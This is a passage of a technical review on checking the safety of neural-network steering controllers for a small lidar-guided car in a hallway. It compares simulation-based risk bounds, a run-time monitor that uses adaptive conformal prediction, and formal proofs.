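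Whether these results apply to the real car depends on how realistic the GAN is. To check this, the researchers compared the steering angles each controller produced from simulated and recorded scans. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution must move to match the other. It was between 0.9 and 2.4 for the GAN, between 2.0 and 7.6 for the noisy lidar and between 2.0 and 7.9 for the lidar with missing rays. The GAN had the smallest distance for every controller. Dropping random rays hardly helped, and for all three TD3 controllers it made the steering less realistic than noise alone did. However, the comparison covers only the first three seconds of each real run, before the car reaches the turn.

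### Predicting the effect of a different lidar

Cleaveland and colleagues also tried to use the risk with one lidar to bound the risk with another. Suppose two cars with different lidars start from the same spot and are never more than a distance Δ apart at the same moment. Their smallest distances to a wall can't differ by more than Δ, so switching lidars raises the risk by at most Δ. If Δ varies from run to run, the conditional value-at-risk rises by at most the conditional value-at-risk of Δ.

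The reasoning is sound, but the bound is too loose to be useful for this car. The researchers simulated 5,000 pairs of runs for each controller, one with missing rays and one with the GAN lidar. The conditional value-at-risk of the gap between the two cars was between 1.5 and 2.4 m. Adding the risk with missing rays gives bounds of 1.6 to 2.5 m for the GAN lidar, which exceed the hallway's width of 1.5 m. These bounds are 11 to 21 times the figures from direct simulation, although the paper calls them "a bit larger".

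The researchers applied the same rule to value-at-risk, where it doesn't hold. The rule requires that the risk of a sum never exceed the sum of the risks, a property that value-at-risk lacks, according to the paper's appendix. Measuring Δ also takes runs with the new lidar, and anyone who has those can compute the new risk directly, as the researchers concede.

### A monitor that predicts violations

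Many run-time monitors raise an alarm when a network's input looks unlike its training data. Lin and colleagues object that unfamiliar input isn't necessarily dangerous. They trained a network to balance a pole on a cart and then changed the pole's mass. The motion no longer resembled the training data, but on average the network still kept the pole up.

Their monitor therefore predicts the danger itself. It uses the car's position, heading and speed and ignores the lidar scan. At each step, it does the following:

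1. A small neural network takes the car's last five states and predicts the next five.
2. The monitor computes the predicted robustness, which is the smallest predicted distance to a wall minus 0.3 m.
3. It raises an alarm if the predicted robustness is below a margin that allows for prediction errors.

For example, if the margin is 0.15 m and the predicted closest approach is 0.42 m, the predicted robustness is 0.12 m and the alarm goes off.

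The margin comes from adaptive conformal prediction. Ordinary conformal prediction sets a margin once from a list of earlier errors, and its guarantee fails if conditions change, so the adaptive version keeps correcting the margin. Five steps after each prediction, the monitor compares the prediction with how close the car really came and adds the error to the list. At first it sets the margin so that 90% of the errors on the list fall within it. It then raises this percentage by 0.45 points whenever a new error exceeds the margin and lowers it by 0.05 points whenever one doesn't. One increase offsets nine decreases, so the share of errors that exceed the margin tends towards one in ten, whatever the data look like.

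With these settings, the share of misses over T steps is on average at most 0.1 + 21/T. This bound is 20.5% for 200 steps, the maximum length of the simulated runs, and gets close to 10% only after thousands of steps. If the monitor raises no alarm throughout, the car keeps its distance, on average, in at least the remaining share of steps.

An average over time is a weak guarantee for a car in a mostly straight hallway, because a monitor that is right on the straights could satisfy it despite being wrong at the corners.

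### Violations caught and false alarms

Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on a 64-neuron DDPG controller from 2020 as it drove around a square of hallways. They simulated four faults: three missing rays, five missing rays, and random noise that added up to 0.9 m or up to 1.0 m to each ray's reading. For each fault, they collected 200 runs and adapted the monitor. Whenever a prediction was far off, the monitor saved that stretch of driving. The researchers then trained extra predictors on groups of similar stretches, and the monitor switched to whichever predictor best suited the car's recent path. It kept the original predictor because retraining on corners made predictions on the straights worse.

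The results for the harsher fault of each kind are below, and those for the milder ones followed similar trends.

| Fault | Version of the monitor | Violations caught | Share of alarms that were false | Average warning, in steps (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no margin | 40% | 7% | 2.8 |
| None | adaptive margin | 90% | 44% | 4.5 |
| Five rays missing | no margin | 48% | 0% | 2.9 |
| Five rays missing | adaptive margin | 56% | 8% | 3.1 |
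| Five rays missing | adaptive margin, extra predictors | 94% | 24% | 4.8 |
| Noise up to 1.0 m | no margin | 79% | 3% | 4.0 |
| Noise up to 1.0 m | adaptive margin | 96% | 39% | 4.8 |
| Noise up to 1.0 m | adaptive margin, extra predictors | 98% | 21% | 4.9 |

The paper reports precision, which is the share of alarms that were correct. The false share in the table is 100% minus precision. The paper does not report the share of safe steps that triggered a false alarm, which would show how often the monitor disturbs a car that is driving well.

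The monitor catches 94% of violations with missing rays only after it has adapted to that fault. Before that, it catches 56%, no more than with a fixed margin from ordinary conformal prediction. The adaptive rule made no difference because missing rays hardly increased the prediction errors overall. The fixed margin still covered 88% of the errors, close to the 90% target, so there was little need to widen it. A monitor can therefore come close to its coverage target on average and still miss nearly half of the violations. Improving detection in a shiny hallway first requires recordings of the car's violations there.

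At ten steps per second, a warning of 4.8 steps is nearly half a second, in which the car travels 1.1 m at top speed. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² would stop within 0.6 m, but these controllers can't brake, and Lin and colleagues don't specify what should happen after an alarm. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) describes a filter that changes the controller's command as little as possible while keeping the car in a safe region. The filter uses a larger safety margin when the network that estimates the car's state is uncertain. One sign of uncertainty is disagreement among several copies of this network trained from different random starting points. The filter kept a simulated F1TENTH car safe with unfamiliar lidar scans, but it has no formal guarantee. Its margin depends on a ratio of error to uncertainty that Yun and Azizan measured on familiar data, and this ratio may differ for unfamiliar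 scans.

Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor has a perfect map and receives the car's exact state. A real car has to estimate its position, often from the lidar, so a reflected ray could cause errors in the controller and the monitor at the same time.

Predicting danger directly from the scan may not work either. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the states from which a racing car can still avoid a collision. They remark that lidar scans lack the information needed for this estimate near sharp turns, where the view is blocked. They instead used a 128 × 128 bird's-eye image of the track around the car, together with the car's speed, rate of turning, slip angle and steering angle. This worked in simulation and on a small physical car, though the latter needed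 a map from a warm-up lap and motion-capture cameras to locate it.

### Samples or proofs

A simulator can run a network of any size or type on a full scan of 1,081 rays, because it computes only one run at a time. Both studies of this car still used only 21 rays. Simulation can also include any kind of noise, whereas even the proof that allows for missing rays treats every returning ray as exact. The 50,000 runs behind each risk bound take about 3.5 million steering decisions, which require little computation with such small networks.

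The best argument for sampling is that it doesn't need a model. Driving the real car down the real hallway often enough gives a bound that accounts for the actual reflections, tyres and steering delays, even if nobody understands them. A theorem about a set of equations can't provide such a bound. But Cleaveland and colleagues sampled a simulator, so their bounds depend on a model as much as a proof does. Their bounds also hold only for the conditions sampled, as the change of lidar showed.

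Proofs are better than sampling at ruling out rare failures. The 2020 proof for a network with 41 rays left out two strips of starting positions, each 2 mm wide, which together make up 2% of the range. If the car crashed from every point in those strips and drove well from everywhere else, a correct proof could not cover the strips, but the car's value-at-risk at level 0.9 would still look good. Sampling can reach stricter levels, but the number of runs needed rises quickly. Showing with 95% confidence that 99.9% of runs are safe takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

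*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* raises another objection to relying on data alone. Such methods often ignore what engineers already know about a system, such as its equations of motion, so their guarantees are looser than necessary.

Unlike a proof or a risk bound computed beforehand, the monitor's guarantee holds even under faults that nobody foresaw, as long as the monitor has access to the car's true state. But the monitor can't show before a run that the car will be safe, and its warning helps only if the car can respond safely in the half-second that remains.
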